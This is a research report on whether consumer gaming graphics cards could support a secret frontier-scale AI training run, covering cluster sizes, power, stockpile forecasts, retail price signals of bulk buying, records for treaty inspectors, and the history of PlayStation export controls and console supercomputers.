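The number of cards for a run is

total FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × time in seconds).

At 30% utilisation, an RTX 4090 does about 50 teraFLOP of useful work per second, or 4.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 100 days. A 100-day run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the usual estimate for GPT-4, would therefore need about 47,000 cards. At 450 watts each, they would draw 21 megawatts.

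| Total FLOP in 100 days | Utilisation | RTX 4090s | Power for the RTX 4090s alone (MW) | RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 10% | 140,000 | 63 | 111,000 |
| | 30% | 47,000 | 21 | 37,000 |
| | 40% | 35,000 | 16 | 28,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 10% | 3.5 million | 1,580 | 2.8 million |
| | 30% | 1.2 million | 526 | 920,000 |
| | 40% | 880,000 | 395 | 690,000 |

Using RTX 5090s would reduce the number of cards needed by about a fifth but save no electricity, because each one draws more power. Host computers, network equipment and cooling would also use power, and could plausibly add half as much again. For comparison, 7,800 H100s at 30% utilisation could do the smaller run with 5.5 megawatts.

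The GPT-4 row agrees with what is known about the real run. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs. If these were A100s, as people usually assume, the run would have taken 99 days at 30% utilisation. An RTX 4090 has 53% of an A100's training speed, so finishing the run in the same time would take nearly twice as many 4090s.

No published run supports any of these utilisation rates at this scale. MEPipe reached about 70% utilisation with 64 RTX 4090s on a 13-billion-parameter model, so 40% isn't out of the question for gaming cards. But 47,000 cards is over 700 times as many, and 1.2 million is over 18,000 times as many. Nobody knows whether utilisation would be 40%, 10% or much lower. The number of cards needed is inversely proportional to utilisation, so a cluster that reached 3% would need ten times as many as one that reached 30%.

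Training for longer than the assumed 100 days would reduce the number of cards needed. In a year, 13,000 RTX 4090s at 30% utilization could do the GPT-4 run, though the Grok 4 run would still need 320,000. A company in a race probably wouldn't accept the longer wait, but a patient government might.

### The IAPS forecasts

A 2024 IAPS study simulated three scenarios for how many high-end gaming cards Chinese actors could stockpile by 2035 if they bought as many as possible.

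In the baseline scenario, the stockpiler imports cards legally but limits its purchases to avoid provoking stricter export controls. IAPS considered this likely if the controls on Chinese chip-making largely worked and the policy on gaming cards didn't change much. In the massive-investment scenario, the stockpiler spends heavily and still has broad access to the market. IAPS used this scenario as an upper bound but called it implausible because the US government would react. In the third scenario, better enforcement reduces the stockpiler's legal imports and forces it to smuggle cards as well.

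IAPS concluded that a well-funded effort could gather hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years, and that better policy and enforcement could cut that number to roughly a third. It expected accelerators to be about three times as fast as gaming cards at training large models in 2025, and about five times as fast in 2035. The stockpile would provide about a fifth or less of the computing power that IAPS forecast from Chinese-made AI chips.

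Even so, IAPS thought the cards would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model using as much computing power as it then expected for GPT-5. After reviewing published research and interviewing experts in distributed computing, it judged that a substantial engineering effort could probably overcome the problems with drivers, card sizes and support.

Two years later, IAPS's price forecast is its least accurate. IAPS wrote that a high-end gaming card cost less than a tenth as much as an accelerator and gave three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. That was right in 2024. With an H100 at $30,000, an RTX 4090 at list price gave 3.1 times the speed per dollar with 32-bit accumulation and 6.3 times in the faster mode. But an RTX 5090 at its November 2026 price of $6,599 costs over a fifth as much as that H100 and offers no more training speed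 per dollar.

Accelerators have also become better value. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100 or H200 by the end of 2025. Even at its original list price, an RTX 5090 would have offered only about 1.4 times the performance per dollar of a GB300.

The speed gap has grown faster than IAPS expected, at least on peak speed. An H100 is 4.7 times as fast as an RTX 5090 for training, and Blackwell Ultra, which went on sale in 2025, is 12 times as fast. Part of Blackwell Ultra's lead comes from joining two chips in one package, but each half is still about six times as fast as the RTX 5090, a larger gap than IAPS forecast for 2035.

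Chinese buying, however, may have gone faster than in the baseline scenario. The million or more gaming and workstation chips that the Financial Times reported for 2026 include an unknown number of RTX 5090s, the kind of card IAPS studied. IAPS ruled out massive investment because it expected the US government to step in. That reason now looks weaker, because the president defended selling chips below the controlled level when the government tightened its rules in November 2026. High prices and Nvidia's limited production seem to be holding buyers back more than the US government is.

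The comparison with Chinese-made chips is harder to test. The same newspaper report put China's own supply at about 3.5 million AI chips in 2026. A million Nvidia cards would be 29% of that by number. But the million includes workstation cards, and the report described them as worse than Huawei's Ascend 910C at most kinds of computing, so their share of the computing power was probably lower. IAPS also predicted that Chinese companies would turn to gaming cards mainly if they couldn't get enough domestic chips, and the report attributes the purchases to such a shortage.

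What IAPS said about capabilities remains untested. The reported purchases were for inference, and no one has published a GPT-4-sized run on gaming cards.

### What one buyer could gather

Most of the 4.2 million cards are in gamers' PCs. A buyer can get only new cards or used ones whose owners are willing to sell.

On the middle estimate, Nvidia and its partners sold about 55,000 RTX 5090s a month between January 2025 and November 2026. A buyer who secretly got a tenth of them would have the 37,000 cards needed for a GPT-4-sized run after seven months. Collecting the 920,000 needed for a Grok 4-sized run would take 14 years at that rate, and Nvidia has reportedly stopped making the card.

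A government may be able to obtain more than a tenth of the cards. If RTX 5090s made up a tenth of the Chinese purchases, Chinese buyers acquired 100,000 of them in one year, or around 15% of world sales. Those cards would be enough for the smaller run, even at 11% utilisation, but they belong to several competing companies.

Cost would also be a constraint, though less of one for a government. At the November price, 37,000 RTX 5090s would cost about $240 million. The roughly 4,600 servers needed to hold them would add about $80 million, excluding the cards, at the prices Sun and colleagues paid for MEPipe's hardware. The larger run would cost roughly $8 billion if the price of the cards stayed the same, which is unlikely for an order of most of the world's RTX 5090s.

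Housed in one place, the smaller cluster would be a medium-sized data centre, which many countries could hide among their existing ones. The larger one would have the peak training speed of 195,000 H100s, close to that of the most powerful AI data centre in the world in February 2025. Epoch AI lists that site, xAI's Colossus 1, at 200,000 H100-equivalents.

To train a frontier model secretly on gaming cards, a cheating government would need most of the RTX 5090s ever made and the electricity supply of a small city. This is the strongest reason to doubt that gaming cards could support such a run, and it holds however well the cards work together. Neither obstacle applies to a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which would need half as many cards as a GPT-4-sized run.

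### Why cards in homes are not a cluster

Using gaming cards where they are would spare a government from buying them, but the computers would have to keep exchanging data during training, because every update to the weights depends on the previous ones. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' home computers, passed 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in 2020 without this constant exchange. Its simulations divide into jobs that each computer can do alone and send back days later.

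Memory is the first obstacle. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP trains a model with about 410 billion parameters. At RoundPipe's 20 bytes per parameter, one copy needs 8.2 terabytes. A good gaming PC has 64 gigabytes of main memory, so at least 128 PCs would be needed to hold one copy, even with nothing else running.

Those 128 PCs would have to work as a pipeline over home internet connections. If the model represents each token by 16,384 numbers, as Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model does, each PC's output for 4,096 tokens is 134 megabytes. Each PC has to upload that much in the forward pass and again in the backward pass, which takes a total of 21 seconds at 100 megabits per second. An RTX 4090 at 30% utilisation needs only 1.6 seconds for its share of the arithmetic, so it would be idle over 90% of the time. Pluralis's hundredfold compression would mostly fix this, but the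 method changes the model's structure, and nobody has published a test of it on a model this large.

People also turn their computers off. Even if each of the 128 PCs were available 95% of the time, all of them would be available at once only about one time in 700. The program would need spare PCs with up-to-date copies of every part of the model, which would also require memory and bandwidth. If owners lent their cards for eight hours a night, matching 47,000 full-time cards would take 140,000 homes, or about 7% of all RTX 4090 owners, and any of those participants could leak a secret project.

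Node0 was a first attempt, and it did about as much computing as a single gaming server could have done in the same time. Later systems will probably do better, but they would need to be enormously better before home cards were useful for a run of this size.

Gaming cards have millions of owners, but ownership of AI accelerators is highly concentrated. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, most of it in large data centres with fast networks. Inspectors could cover most of the accelerator stock by dealing with those five companies.

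A more realistic middle option for a cheating government would be to spread the gaming cards across a few hundred small server rooms. Eleven servers like the ones in RoundPipe's test, with 88 RTX 4090s in total, could hold one copy of the 410-billion-parameter model. The cards would draw about 40 kilowatts, which many ordinary business premises can supply. A run of 47,000 cards would need about 530 such rooms, with the servers in each room training their own copy and exchanging updates with the other rooms every few hours. Most published experiments with that kind of training used 16 copies or fewer.

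## Retail prices and shortages as evidence of bulk buying

If someone bought 50,000 RTX 5090s in a month, shops around the world would probably run out, but if the purchases were spread over a year, their effect on prices could be mistaken for ordinary market movement. An inspector can see from prices that cards are unusually scarce, but past shortages had several causes at once, and working out how much each one mattered took months or years.

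### How a large purchase shows up

The supply of graphics cards is nearly fixed in the short run because Nvidia orders chips and memory months ahead. A sudden large purchase therefore mostly takes cards that other people would have bought.

Shops run low on stock before they raise prices, because big retailers change their prices slowly. Resellers who still have cards then ask for more, and shops follow when they restock. People who can't find an affordable new card look for a used one, so used prices rise too. In September 2026, the first stage took less than a week. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* reports that retailers' own stock almost disappeared, leaving only third-party sellers on sites such as Newegg and Amazon.

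Prices for pre-built PCs and in physical shops can lag behind online prices for separate cards. Windows Central's *I discovered it's cheaper to buy an entire pre-built RTX 5090* (2026) found an HP gaming PC containing an RTX 5090 for $4,389.99 when the cheapest separate card at Newegg cost $4,799.99. PC makers' prices lag because they buy parts in bulk in advance. Cnews.cz's *RIP GeForce RTX 5090. Nejvýkonnější herní GPU mizí z trhu* reports that the American chain Micro Center sometimes had cards in its stores for $4,400 to $5,300 while third-party sellers on Newegg wanted $6,550 to $9,300. An inspector who followed only online prices would overestimate the shortage.

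### Which purchases would show

The middle estimate in the previous section implies sales of about 55,000 RTX 5090s a month, or 660,000 a year. To estimate how a large purchase affects the price, suppose that ordinary buyers together spend the same total on the card whatever it costs. If a new buyer takes a tenth of the supply, ordinary buyers spend that total on the remaining nine-tenths, so the price rises by a ninth, or about 11%.

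| Cards bought | Share of a year's RTX 5090 sales (middle estimate) | Share on the high and low supply estimates | Price rise if spread over a year | Price rise if bought in one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.8% | 0.2% to 2% | 0.8% | 10% |
| 50,000 | 8% | 2% to 18% | 8% | elevenfold on paper |
| 1 million | 150% | 44% to 370% | more than the whole supply | more than the whole supply |

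A purchase of 5,000 cards spread over a year would go unnoticed. Buying a million would raise the price by almost 80% even on the high supply estimate, which would be impossible to miss. It is harder to tell whether a purchase of 50,000 would be noticed. An 8% rise over a year might stand out in a calm market, but the price of the RTX 5090 rose by about that much in two months in summer 2026.

A GPT-4-sized run would take about 37,000 RTX 5090s, or 6% of a year's sales. Prices are therefore least useful for detecting purchases of roughly the size that a treaty inspector would most want to find.

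### The mining booms

Mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum on gaming cards became profitable in 2017. Miners compete for newly issued coins by running huge numbers of calculations. Jon Peddie Research estimated that they bought over 3 million graphics boards that year, worth $776 million. This was only about 6% of all boards, so the simple calculation above predicts a price rise of about 6%. But the most popular mining cards had roughly doubled in price by January 2018, because miners concentrated on a few mid-range models. A buyer who wants one particular card will likewise affect its price more than the buyer's share of the whole market suggests.

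By June 2017, within weeks of the first shortages, journalists had blamed them on mining, but its scale took much longer to establish. Nvidia's sales staff, particularly in China, reported that year that mining was increasing demand for gaming cards, but Nvidia left this out of two quarterly reports to investors. In May 2022 it agreed to pay the US Securities and Exchange Commission $5.5 million over the omission, without admitting or denying the findings. The bank RBC Capital Markets estimated Nvidia's mining revenue in 2017 and 2018 at $1.95 billion, while the company's own figures came to about $600 million.

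The second boom was harder to interpret because mining didn't start the shortage. Nvidia's RTX 30 cards sold out at launch in September 2020, when pandemic demand for gaming PCs was high and chip factories were short of capacity. Mining became very profitable only around the end of the year. By late February 2021, the RTX 3080, which had a list price of $699, averaged over $2,000 on eBay, according to Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023). The median price of an RTX 3090 was $2,889, almost twice its list price.

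Even Nvidia could only roughly estimate its sales to miners, at $100 million to $300 million in the quarter to January 2021. Jon Peddie Research estimated that miners and speculators bought 700,000 boards in the first three months of 2021. That was about 6% of the boards shipped, so the figure reported in headlines, a quarter of all cards sold, could only apply to the more expensive models.

These estimates can be checked against public data on the Ethereum network's total mining speed. It rose from roughly 300 trillion to 600 trillion hashes per second between January and May 2021, an increase equal to the output of 5 million RTX 3070s. Older cards and purpose-built machines provided part of that, but the increase suggests that the estimate of 700,000 a quarter was too low. There is no similar public total for AI computing.

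### The RTX 4090 and the 2023 controls

The export rule that the US government announced on 17 October 2023 drove up RTX 4090 prices in China. Shops there were soon asking more than 20,000 yuan for the card, compared with a list price of 12,999 yuan, and a few listings reached 50,000. The lowest US price also rose, from near the $1,599 list price to around $2,000 by early December.

Gamers, resellers and AI companies all had a reason to buy cards before the rule took effect a month later, so it was impossible to tell from the prices who was buying. Reports of the conversion workshops didn't appear until the end of the year.

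### The RTX 5090's price

Published RTX 5090 prices measure different things. Tom's Hardware's *Data suggests RTX 5090 prices are slowly stabilizing* averages completed eBay sales from the weeks after launch. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* gives the lowest price for a new card in late summer 2026 and a year earlier. *«GeForce RTX 5090 за $2000» на самом деле стоит уже $4700* (2026) gives the median offer price for August 2026. TechRadar's *RTX 5090s are going for as much as $9000* (2026) gives the lowest US price on 14 September, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages* gives third-party sellers' asking prices in October. TechRadar's *Black Friday 2026 graphics card deals* (2026) gives a Black Friday offer price.

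| Date | US price | Type of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $1,999 | list price | Nvidia |
| February to March 2025 | $6,000, falling to $4,000 | average completed eBay sale | Tom's Hardware |
| Late summer 2025 | $2,250 | cheapest new card | Tom's Hardware |
| June 2026 | $4,299 | median | Tom's Hardware |
| 12 August 2026 | $4,700 | median | *«GeForce RTX 5090 за $2000» на самом деле стоит уже $4700* |
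| Early September 2026 | $5,199 | lowest online price | Tom's Hardware |
| 14 September 2026 | $6,389 | lowest online price | TechRadar |
| Second half of October 2026 | $7,300 to $8,500 | third-party asking prices | Tom's Hardware |
| 15 November 2026 | $6,599 | cheapest at Newegg | Tom's Hardware |
| Late November 2026 | $6,500 | sale price at Newegg | TechRadar |

Only the prices from early 2025 are known to be what buyers paid. The others may be asking prices, which can be much higher. Tom's Hardware's *MSI RTX 5090 Lightning Z GPUs listed on eBay* found a limited-edition card on offer for almost $27,000 when completed sales of the same model were between $6,700 and $8,800. Some of the September sellers may not have had a card to sell, since buyers had recently complained in reviews of one of the cheapest Amazon sellers that their orders never arrived. Playtech's *Mii de plăci video Nvidia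 RTX 5090, dezmembrate în fabrici din China* describes later listings at $8,500 to $10,000 as some sellers' asking prices rather than typical sale prices.

The lowest price from a retailer with its own stock is a safer measure. By that measure, the card's price had slightly more than tripled by November, and the October peak is uncertain.

### Why the price rose

Tariffs explain little of the price increase. In the year to late summer 2026, the price of the cheapest RTX 5090 rose by 122% in the United States and by 116% in Germany, where American tariffs don't apply. Prices also jumped in Switzerland, where Galaxus reports that one model went from just under 3,700 francs at the beginning of August to over 5,300 by mid-September.

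The memory shortage affected every card. Geo News' *Nvidia RTX 5000 GPU shortage worsens due to RAM crisis* (2026) linked it to the scarcity of RTX 50 cards as early as January, though based only on one seller's account. According to Windows Central, in July Nvidia raised the price of the chip-and-memory kits it sells to card makers, by up to 30% in some reports.

The price of a cheaper card can be used to estimate roughly how much of the RTX 5090's price increase is due to memory. The RTX 5060 Ti comes with 8 or 16 gigabytes. The larger version cost about $50 more at list price and $261 more in late summer 2026, so the price of the extra eight gigabytes had risen by about $210. At that rate, the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes would add about $850. The card was then selling for $3,000 above its list price, so memory accounts for less than a third of the increase. The share could be even smaller,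 because people who run AI models also prefer the 16-gigabyte RTX 5060 Ti, and their demand may have widened the price gap between the two versions.

The gap between the RTX 5090's markup and that of other cards then widened. In a ten-country survey from the start of September, the RTX 5090 cost 136% more than its list price, compared with 28% for graphics cards on average (Connor, 2026, *GPU prices are now 28% above MSRP on average*). By November it was 236% above list, while most other cards were about 50% above, according to TecnoAndroid's *RTX 5090 in calo, ma costa ancora il 236% in più* (2026). Something specific to the RTX 5090 must have been raising its price.

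Nvidia may have been making fewer RTX 5090s. On 10 October a leaker claimed that the company would use all the RTX 5090's chips in its workstation cards. IT之家's *英伟达否认 RTX 5090 停产传闻，承认供应链产能受限* reports that Jeff Fisher, the head of Nvidia's PC business, denied this in Taipei six days later, but admitted that production capacity was limited. Hardwareluxx notes that Nvidia didn't say how many RTX 5090s it would make or how it would divide the chips. Nvidia could therefore have cut production severely without stopping it.

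Events in Japan support the supply explanation. Deliveries there began to recover around 3 November, and the price of one model fell by 18.6% at one shop and 22% at another, according to *Видеокарты NVIDIA рухнули на 22% сразу после ухода Дженсена Хуанга*. 24.kg's *Видеокарты по всему миру подорожали на 44 процента* reports that across the ten surveyed countries, the price of the RTX 5090 fell by 4% in November while the average card's price rose by 6%.

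The evidence for bulk buying by AI companies is weaker than the headlines suggest. It rests largely on photographs of pallets of RTX 5090s, supposedly at server builders, and at least one of them looks AI-generated. Cnews.cz counts over 100 boxes in one picture and 160 in another. Even if both pictures are genuine, the boxes amount to about half a percent of a month's sales. Cnews.cz suggests more plausible AI buyers, namely small companies and individual developers who bought their own cards when cloud AI services became expensive. Thousands of these small purchases could cause shortages even if nobody was building a cluster.

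The price of workstation cards also limits what AI companies should be willing to pay for gaming cards. GamesRadar+ puts the RTX PRO 6000 workstation card at $16,000. That card trains 2.4 times as fast as the RTX 5090, so an RTX 5090 priced above about $6,650 is worse value for training, even before the cost of extra servers. Above about $5,300, it also offers less memory per dollar. A company that could find the workstation card would have little reason to pay $8,500 for an RTX 5090.

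Speculation probably explains much of the October peak. TechRadar points out that reports of a shortage make people buy early, which worsens the shortage. The leaker's claim was likely to have this effect, and prices eased after Nvidia denied it and stock returned. The claim can't explain the whole rise, because the lowest price had already gone up by 23% in the first half of September, weeks earlier.

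Tom's Hardware blamed Chinese conversion workshops for emptying American shops. But in September, many of the Newegg sellers offering RTX 5090s to Americans were in Hong Kong, which is odd if the workshops were buying every card they could get. Perhaps the workshops wouldn't pay the Newegg prices.

Most likely, memory costs raised all GPU prices, limited production and widespread AI demand made the RTX 5090 particularly scarce, and panic added a temporary peak. Prices alone can't distinguish bulk buying from a production cut, since both leave fewer cards for everyone else.

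### False alarms, misses and delay

An inspector who investigated every sharp price rise would waste a lot of time, because many have causes other than secret bulk buying. RTX 5090s were so scarce just after launch that they sold for an average of $6,000 on eBay, and that shortage can be explained without a secret buyer. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the cheapest RTX 5050, a basic card that nobody would choose for a large training run, went from $310 to $420 in the United States, while the price hardly moved in most of the other nine countries surveyed.

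Bulk buying can also happen without showing up in retail prices. Chinese AI companies were reportedly rushing to stockpile RTX 50 cards in spring 2025, yet by late summer an American could buy an RTX 5090 for $250 above list price. Either the stockpiling was small or production grew enough to offset its effect on prices.

The table shows how long outsiders took to explain each of these shortages.

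| Shortage | First visible | Explanation involving bulk or specialised buyers | First estimate of how much they bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mining boom | spring 2017 | June 2017 | early 2018 |
| Second mining boom | September 2020 | early 2021 | February 2021 |
| RTX 4090 before the export rule | October 2023 | late 2023 | early 2024, for workshops only |
| RTX 5090 | January 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026, mixed with workstation cards |

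The shortages took between a few weeks and eight months to explain, and the first estimates of scale were unreliable. In a case like the one in 2026, a 100-day training run could be over before anyone worked out why cards were scarce. Miners also talked openly about what they were doing, which a government breaking a treaty would not do.

A price alarm is most useful as a reason to ask for better records. It deserves more attention if the price rise affects only cards with a lot of memory, appears in several countries and continues after new deliveries arrive.

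### Records that would identify a buyer

Companies and governments already hold most of the data that an inspector would need.

| Data | Who holds it | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips allocated to each product | Nvidia | whether supply fell or demand rose | doesn't identify the final buyer |
| Sales by customer | card makers, distributors and large retailers | unusually large orders | resellers can sit between the distributor and the user |
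| Completed sales | eBay, Amazon and Newegg | what buyers really paid, and repeat buyers | misses private deals |
| Warranty registrations | card makers | batches of cards that never reach ordinary owners | many gamers never register |
| Customs declarations | national customs agencies | shipments building up in one country | product categories are broad, and smuggled cards are missing |
| Prices by country | price-comparison sites and retailers | where demand is strongest | taxes and slow deliveries also cause gaps |

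Only the last of these is largely public, and it needs careful adjustment. In September 2026 the cheapest RTX 5090 cost $6,549 in the United States and about £4,500 in Britain, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU prices skyrocket to $9,000* (2026). The British price includes 20% tax, so the price before tax was £3,750, or around $5,100. A gap of over $1,400 should lead traders to buy in Britain and sell in America. If the gap lasted for months, either something would have to be stopping them or American demand would have to be growing faster than they could ship.

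High prices can also keep shelves full without cards being plentiful. In October, *NVIDIA Assures Consumers That The RTX 5090 Has Not Been Discontinued* reported plenty of cards on Malaysian shelves at about 28,000 ringgit (nearly $6,900) each, while American retailers had none. The high price had put Malaysian buyers off.

Sales records broken down by customer would help most. Someone who buys cards by the pallet probably gets them from a manufacturer or a large distributor, and there are far fewer of those than shops. These suppliers have commercial reasons to keep their customer lists private, so a treaty would have to require them to give access. The SEC case suggests this access would be useful, because Nvidia's sales staff were reporting mining demand in 2017 while outsiders were still trying to estimate it from prices.

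## PlayStation export rules and console supercomputers

In 2000 the Japanese government restricted exports of the PlayStation 2, partly because it might help guide missiles. That December, American news outlets reported that Iraq was buying thousands of them to build a supercomputer. The story was probably false, but within a few years American scientists and then the US Air Force had built working clusters out of PlayStations.

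### Japan's export rule

Sony released the PlayStation 2 in Japan on 4 March 2000 and shipped 1.4 million in the first month. In mid-April the Japanese press revealed that the trade ministry had classed the console and its memory card as "general-purpose products related to conventional weapons". According to Widescreen Review's *Japan Slaps Export Controls On PlayStation2* (2000), the PlayStation 2 was the first games console covered by Japan's export-control law.

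An exporter needed a licence for restricted goods worth more than 50,000 yen. The console cost 39,800 yen, so a traveller could take one abroad without a licence, but not two. (Some reports at the time said "more than two", which doesn't fit the prices.) The penalty was up to five years in prison or a fine of $18,900, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*. A limit based on value loosens as electronics get cheaper. If Sony had cut the price to 25,000 yen, a traveller could have taken two equally powerful consoles without a licence.

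Accounts differ on what triggered the control. The newspaper Asahi pointed to the console's ability to process detailed images quickly, which camera-guided missiles also need. Hong (2000), in *Loosened Controls*, says the ministry first acted in March because of the console's encryption and added the weapons concern in April. The memory card suggests that encryption was at least part of the reason, because the card couldn't process images but did use encryption to protect saved data.

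The restriction hardly affected Sony. Chang (2000) reports in *Sony* that the company already had permission to export to the United States and Europe, and that its officials expected little more than extra paperwork. By 18 April, two days after the first newspaper stories, the ministry had reclassified the console as a general-purpose product and was simplifying the export procedure.

The international limits changed soon afterwards. Japan and the United States belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that keeps a common list of goods with military uses. In 2000 the list covered graphics hardware that could draw more than 3 million vectors (short lines) per second. Sony advertised that the PlayStation 2 could draw up to 75 million polygons per second. A polygon isn't the same as a vector, but the console was almost certainly over the limit, which may be why it was placed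 under export controls.

In December 2000 the group raised the graphics limit 67-fold, to 200 million vectors per second. The United States adopted the change the following April in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items* (2001), which cites "rapid technological advances" and doesn't mention the PlayStation. The same rule less than doubled the limit for ordinary processors, from 3,500 to 6,500 million operations per second. Since the graphics limit rose so much more, games had evidently pushed graphics hardware forward much faster than the people writing the list expected. A few months later the US Commerce Secretary, Don Evans, argued for a new export law by saying "Yesterday's supercomputer is today's Playstation" (Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Don Evans Applauds Senate Passage of Export Administration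 Act* (2001)).

Raising an export rule's performance limit to exempt a games console also exempts every professional product of the same speed. The 2023 US rule on AI chips avoids this by setting stricter limits for products sold for data centres.

### The Iraq report

The story that Iraq was buying up PlayStation 2s began on 19 December 2000 on the American news site WorldNetDaily. Farah (2000), in *Why Iraq's buying up Sony PlayStation 2's*, cited unnamed intelligence sources and a secret Defense Intelligence Agency report. As many as 4,000 of the consoles had supposedly gone from the United States to Iraq in the previous two or three months. One source thought that 12 to 15 linked consoles could control a drone.

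The timing was already a problem because the PlayStation 2 had gone on sale in America less than eight weeks earlier and shops had sold out.

Three days later, NBC News reported a more modest version of the story, which Dunne (2000) summarises in *NBC News Says Iraqis Buying Up Playstations*. A month earlier, an informant had told US Customs that a group with ties to Iraq was buying thousands of PlayStations from toy shops in Detroit. Investigators found that the group had failed to get any PlayStation 2s and had bought 1,400 original PlayStations instead. They couldn't confirm that these had gone to Iraq. The original model dated from 1994 and had 2 megabytes of main memory and no network port, so 1,400 of them would have made a very poor supercomputer.

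Sony called the story groundless and said nobody could have collected that many PlayStation 2s during the shortage. Sony had an interest in denying it, but Roger Majak, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, was also doubtful. He pointed out that ordinary desktop PCs were more efficient and easier to buy, and assumed that a government breaking the rules would want something more powerful than a chip in a toy (Krebs (2000), in *Saddam Couldn't Get Playstations If He Tried*).

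American export controls seem to have covered the PlayStation 2 in Iraq's case, although NBC said that none applied to such toys. The limit for Iraq was 6 million operations per second, about a thousandth of the speed of a fast PC, and Majak thought the console almost certainly exceeded it. Consoles could still escape scrutiny because United Nations sanctions, which banned computer hardware, classed them as toys, and customs officers didn't inspect toys closely (Huffman, 2000, *Experts weigh in on Iraqi Playstations*).

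Huffman's experts doubted that the consoles would be much use. A games specialist said that the PlayStation 2 as sold couldn't link processors in parallel, and a defence consultant thought Iraq's old Soviet missiles were too inaccurate for better computers to make them a threat. By January, The Japan Times' *The dangers that lie ahead* (2001) had repeated the figure of 4,000 but lengthened the buying period to a year. No one has publicly shown that Iraq received the consoles or used them militarily.

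At 6.5 billion operations per second each, 4,000 PlayStation 2s would have had a combined peak speed about twice that of ASCI White, then the world's fastest computer, though at lower precision. But in December 2000 a buyer had no standard way to connect them or to run ordinary scientific software on them. The combined peak speed of consumer machines is a poor measure of their usefulness until someone shows that they can work together.

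The investigation is a fairly encouraging precedent for an inspector. The tip was partly right, since somebody was buying consoles in bulk. Within about a month investigators knew the number and model of the consoles, and knowing the model did more to settle the question.

### The first PlayStation cluster

Sony later sold a kit that let owners run Linux, the operating system most scientific clusters use, on the PlayStation 2. It included a network connection and a hard disk, and it gave programmers direct access to the two vector units that the console used for 3D graphics.

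In 2003 the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois put 70 of these consoles in a rack and connected them through an Ethernet switch. They ran the Message Passing Interface, a standard system for exchanging data between programs on separate computers, according to NCSA's *Playing the Supercomputer Game*. The games specialist's claim was therefore true of the console as sold, but not of what it could do with an official accessory.

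Markoff (2003) reported in the New York Times that the parts cost a little more than $50,000 at retail prices. NCSA bought 100 consoles and kept 30 in reserve. The consoles cost under $200 each, so they made up less than $20,000 of the total.

The researchers believed the cluster might reach half a trillion operations per second, a theoretical maximum based on roughly 70 times the peak speed of one console. They hadn't yet written software that could move data in and out of the processor fast enough, and each console had only 32 megabytes of memory. The cluster did run useful calculations in quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds quarks together. But several supercomputing experts told Markoff that its memory and bandwidth were too limited for broader use.

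Markoff also mentions a new Nvidia graphics card that could do 51 billion operations per second, as many as eight of the consoles combined. NCSA treated its cluster as practice for using hardware like this.

### Clusters of PlayStation 3s

The PlayStation 3, released in late 2006, was a much better building block. Sony, IBM and Toshiba had designed its processor, the Cell, for servers as well as games. The Cell combined one general-purpose core with up to eight simpler cores for fast arithmetic. Sony also let owners install Linux without a special kit.

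The Cell was hard to program because its fast cores could work only on data the programmer had first moved into their small local memories. Moss (2018), in *The PlayStation Supercomputer*, says this difficulty held back sales of Cell-based servers. Each console also had only 256 megabytes of main memory and was slow at the 64-bit arithmetic that many scientific programs need. Webster (2007), in *NC State Engineer Creates First Academic Playstation 3 Computing Cluster*, quotes a builder of an early cluster on both of these limitations.

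Gaurav Khanna, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, wanted to simulate black holes but doubted that a public science agency would pay for games consoles. Sony gave him eight, and his dean then paid for eight more. Khanna told Moss that one $400 console performed as well as 16 to 32 processor cores in a server costing several thousand dollars, and that a conventional system would have cost about ten times as much. He has published around 20 papers using PlayStation clusters.

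In December 2008 an international team of cryptographers announced that it had used about 200 PlayStation 3s at EPFL, a Swiss university, to forge a web certificate. A browser trusts a website because a certificate authority has signed the site's certificate. The authority signs only a short fingerprint of the certificate, and some authorities still calculated that fingerprint with MD5, an old method. The team constructed two certificates with the same MD5 fingerprint and had an authority sign the harmless one. The signature was also valid on the other certificate, which would have let its owner sign certificates for any website. The consoles did the main part of the search for matching fingerprints in about 18 hours. The team gave the forged certificate an expiry date in the past to prevent misuse.

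The largest cluster was Condor, which the Air Force Research Laboratory completed in 2010. The laboratory was interested in fast, low-power chips for drones and had been impressed by Khanna's results. The laboratory started with about 300 consoles and expanded to 1,760. According to Moss, Condor could do 500 trillion operations per second and cost $2 million, which the laboratory estimated at 5% to 10% of the price of an equivalent system.

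The consoles can't have provided all of that speed. A PlayStation 3 running Linux could do at most about 180 billion 32-bit operations per second, so 1,760 of them would peak at 316 trillion. Condor also contained 168 GPUs, which must have supplied most of the rest. Moss calls Condor the 33rd most powerful supercomputer in the world, but the usual ranking measures 64-bit arithmetic, at which the consoles were far slower.

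| Cluster | Consoles | Cost | Memory of all consoles | Network port on each console | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSA | 70 PlayStation 2s | just over $50,000 | 2.2 GB | 100 megabits per second | particle physics |
| Khanna | 16 PlayStation 3s | $6,400 at $400 each, half of them donated | 4 GB | 1 gigabit per second | black holes |
| EPFL | about 200 PlayStation 3s | about $80,000 at $400 each | 51 GB | 1 gigabit per second | certificate forgery |
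| Condor | 1,760 PlayStation 3s, plus 168 GPUs | $2 million | 450 GB | 1 gigabit per second | drone footage and other images |

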